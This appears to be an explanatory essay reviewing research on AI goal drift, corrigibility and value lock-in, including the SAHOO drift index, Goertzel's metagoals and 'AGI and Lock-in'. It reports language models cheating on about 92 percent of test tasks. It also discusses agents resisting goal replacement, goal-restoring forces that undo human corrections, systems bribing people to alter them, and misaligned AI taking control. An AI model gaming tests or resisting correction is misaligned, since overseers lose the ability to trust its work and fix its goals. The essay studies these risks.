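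The language models still cheated on about 92 percent of tasks, because their goal of passing the tests encouraged it. The transformation doesn't make a bad goal better, but it removes the agent's reason to stop people from replacing that goal. It doesn't pull the agent back by itself, because someone still has to notice a problem and send an update. The experiment changed only the models' instructions, and Hudson leaves training on the transformed goal to later work.

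### Comparing each version with the first

People can correct drift only if they notice it. *SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) measures drift from the initial model instead of the previous version, so that small changes can't add up unseen. They tested the language model Qwen3-8B on 189 tasks, divided equally between programming, mathematics and truthfulness. After each answer, the system turned an evaluation of it into a prompt for the next attempt, without retraining the model.

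Their Goal Drift Index combines four differences between the latest answer and the first:

index = 0.38 × meaning + 0.29 × distribution + 0.21 × structure + 0.12 × vocabulary.

"Distribution" compares the spread of recent answers with the original spread. Each part of the index is 0 if nothing has changed. Sahoo and colleagues chose the weights and a warning threshold of 0.44 in a calibration phase in which people labelled answers that had drifted. The system checked the answers against explicit rules, such as a ban on fabrication. It ran for at most 20 cycles, and would stop earlier if the index passed the threshold, if an answer broke all the rules or if quality seemed likely to fall back.

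| Task | Quality at start | Quality at end | Average drift | Rule violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 | 0 |
| Truthfulness | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 | 170 |

Average drift rose at first, then levelled off after three to five cycles. Just over half of the violations in the truthfulness tasks were fabrications. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that making answers more fluent may also make them less factual.

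The experiment can't establish that a restoring force caused the levelling off, although it looks like the effect of one. The researchers say that a system without safeguards would probably drift more, but they didn't run one for comparison. The system was also designed to stop when drift passed the threshold, which by itself helps keep the average low. The paper is inconsistent about how the runs ended. It gives the share of tasks that converged as 27.5 percent in one place and 91.5 percent in another. It also counts 3,780 cycles in total, exactly 20 per task, although most tasks supposedly converged at around the eighth cycle.

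The index is also a poor measure of goals. If a model corrects a wrong solution to a mathematics problem, its answer may change a great deal though its goal is the same. The index can also miss large changes. An answer with an unrelated meaning scores 0.5 for meaning, which adds only 0.19 to the index. Even with the greatest possible change in structure, the total would be 0.40, still below the threshold.

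Comparing each version of the agent with the first is still a good idea, but Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that it can't reveal a fault the first version already had. They also warn that human oversight may stop working for very capable or deceptive systems.

### A goal about goals

An agent might also correct its own drift. In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposes giving the agent a metagoal, a goal about how its other goals may change. He doubts that designers can rely on making part of a system unchangeable, because the other parts will often change in ways that bypass it, and the system might bribe or persuade someone to alter it.

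His main tool is the contraction mapping theorem. Let *F* be a rule that turns an agent's present state into its next one, and let *d* measure the distance between two states. *F* is a contraction if there is a number *c* below 1 such that, for any two states *x* and *y*,

*d*(*F*(*x*), *F*(*y*)) ≤ *c* × *d*(*x*, *y*).

Repeating a contraction leads to the same state, called its fixed point, wherever the process starts, provided the space of states has no gaps where a limit should be. Goertzel applies this to probability distributions over an agent's possible states, so the fixed point is a settled pattern of behaviour. The metagoal guides the agent's changes so that they behave like a contraction, at least on average.

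But a fixed point needn't be where the agent began. Suppose each update halves the number of paperclips an agent would give up for a staple and then adds 1. This is a contraction with *c* = 0.5. An agent that starts at 0 moves to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and eventually values a staple as much as two paperclips. Its goals will be very stable by then, but they will have changed.

Goertzel also describes a metagoal that allows goals to change at a moderate pace, and versions in which the metagoal and the measure of distance change too. Some of these rely on Schauder's theorem, which shows that a fixed point exists but gives no direct way to find it, so he uses methods that find an approximate one. The paper only sketches its proofs, so its claims about AI are much less secure than the theorems it builds on.

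### Goals that grow back

Drift also comes from changes that an agent doesn't choose, such as damage or forgetting. Goertzel, in *Goals That Grow Back* (2026), distinguishes three ways of having a goal:

- A *stored* goal exists as a statement somewhere in the system.
- A *stable* goal also limits the system's deliberate changes to itself.
- A *possessed* goal comes back if someone deletes the statement, because the rest of the system rebuilds it.

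A person's honesty is an example of a possessed goal. It shows in their habits and in their memories of how lies have hurt them. If they forgot that honesty mattered to them, the rest of their mind might restore the goal. Goertzel thinks most AI systems only store their goals, because they would pursue the opposite goal if someone changed the prompt.

He imagines a Lyapunov function that measures how far a system is from securely possessing its goal. Ordinary thinking and repair should lower this measure, and damage should raise it only in proportion to the damage's size. The system also needs a gate that deliberate changes must pass through, because a single large change can destroy its goals even if it has repair. It still needs repair because some damage never passes through the gate and gradually wears the goals away.

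An agent's drift from its goals stays bounded as long as repair between changes removes more drift than the next round of changes and damage adds. The changes themselves don't have to bring the agent closer to its goals, and longer repair periods allow larger changes. Suppose repair halves the drift every day and the designers want to keep it at or below 0.4. With one day between changes, each change can add up to 0.2. With three days, repair leaves an eighth of the drift, so each change can add up to 0.35.

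Goertzel proposes to test this by copying a system, damaging the copy in controlled ways and recording how quickly its goals recover. If different repair processes rebuild different goals from the same damage, the tests could reveal that the original goal was never definite. They could also show how an attacker might remove a goal indirectly, by depriving the repair process of computing resources.

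Nobody has published such a measurement yet. Goertzel's post summarises a technical paper that he developed in dialogue with AI systems, and it describes the experiments as a next step. He believes that agents built on his OmegaClaw software can possess goals, but this has not been tested either.

### Could goals last for millions of years?

*AGI and Lock-in* makes the most ambitious case for lasting stability. It argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, would make it possible to build an institution that pursued the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

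First, the institution has to store its goals without error. It could keep them as complete digital minds that can answer questions about new situations, with copies in many places. Suppose it keeps three copies of every bit and regularly corrects any copy that disagrees with the other two. If each copy has an independent one-in-a-million chance of changing between checks, the chance that at least two change is about three in a trillion. A disaster could affect nearby copies together, so the copies have to be far apart.

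But error correction can't prevent drift that comes from learning, because the computer is then working exactly as it should. Finnveden and colleagues propose several further safeguards:

- The institution regularly resets its AI systems to versions it has tested.
- For an important decision, it starts fresh copies of the original mind and tells them only what they need to know.
- It presents the facts to different copies in different orders, to see whether the order affects their judgement.
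- Less experienced copies supervise those that have learned more.

Taking a majority vote among copies removes random drift but not a bias they all share. The supervisors could miss that bias too if they learn the same things. An original mind must also learn about a changed world before it can judge it, and that learning may alter what its goals refer to. If the copies kept disagreeing, the institution could choose a safe option and avoid the question in future. At the extreme, it could stop all philosophical and technological progress.

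These safeguards require a solution to the alignment problem, the problem of building AI systems that pursue the goals their designers intend. Finnveden and colleagues argue that solving a relatively easy version of the problem would be enough for lock-in. The systems would not need to be more capable than people, and their values would only need to be similar enough to their makers'. A dominant institution could also use slow and expensive methods, because it could ban competing AI systems.

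They think such a solution is likely with enough time and effort, but they don't claim that anyone will find it in time. If nobody does, they expect misaligned AI systems to take control.

Their claim is about what is feasible, not what will happen. They are confident that an institution could store information and, once dominant, resist attacks. They are less sure about alignment and drift, because they can't identify and rule out every possible source of change. Still, they think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to. Encounters with alien civilisations could also end the institution's dominance.

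### The cost of resisting change

A force that restores an agent's original goals will also undo a correction to them. Suppose engineers discover that they gave the paperclip maker the wrong goal and change it. If each later update removes 10 percent of the remaining distance from the original goal, only about 12 percent of the correction will remain after 20 updates. The agent's memories and habits might also rebuild a possessed goal after the engineers delete it. To make the correction last, the engineers would have to change whatever the agent uses to restore its goal.

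*AGI and Lock-in* describes this danger on a much larger scale. An institution whose values wouldn't survive philosophical scrutiny could preserve them by preventing that scrutiny. Locking in bad values could be an existential catastrophe, one that permanently ruins humanity's future. The danger grows with time, because a society with even a small, constant yearly risk of entering a state it can't leave will probably enter one eventually. Some stability might therefore be necessary to stop bad values from becoming permanent.

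Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as voting or moral reflection. This would let people correct mistakes without allowing accidental drift. But the institution would have to protect voting and reflection from manipulation, and people would have to agree on what counted as manipulation.

Corrigible agents carry the opposite risk, because an agent that accepts any update sent through an official channel will also accept a harmful one. Hudson warns that someone could use the channel to replace a goal that benefits society with one that serves private interests, and recommends limits on who can send updates and what they can change. These limits also have to keep working after the agent is updated.

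Designers could reduce the conflict by keeping a copy of the original agent for comparison, without automatically restoring its goals. They would measure how far each successor had moved from the copy and let people decide whether the change was an improvement. They could then correct mistakes in the original goals and notice drift more easily. The decision would still depend on people whose values might have changed since they built the original.
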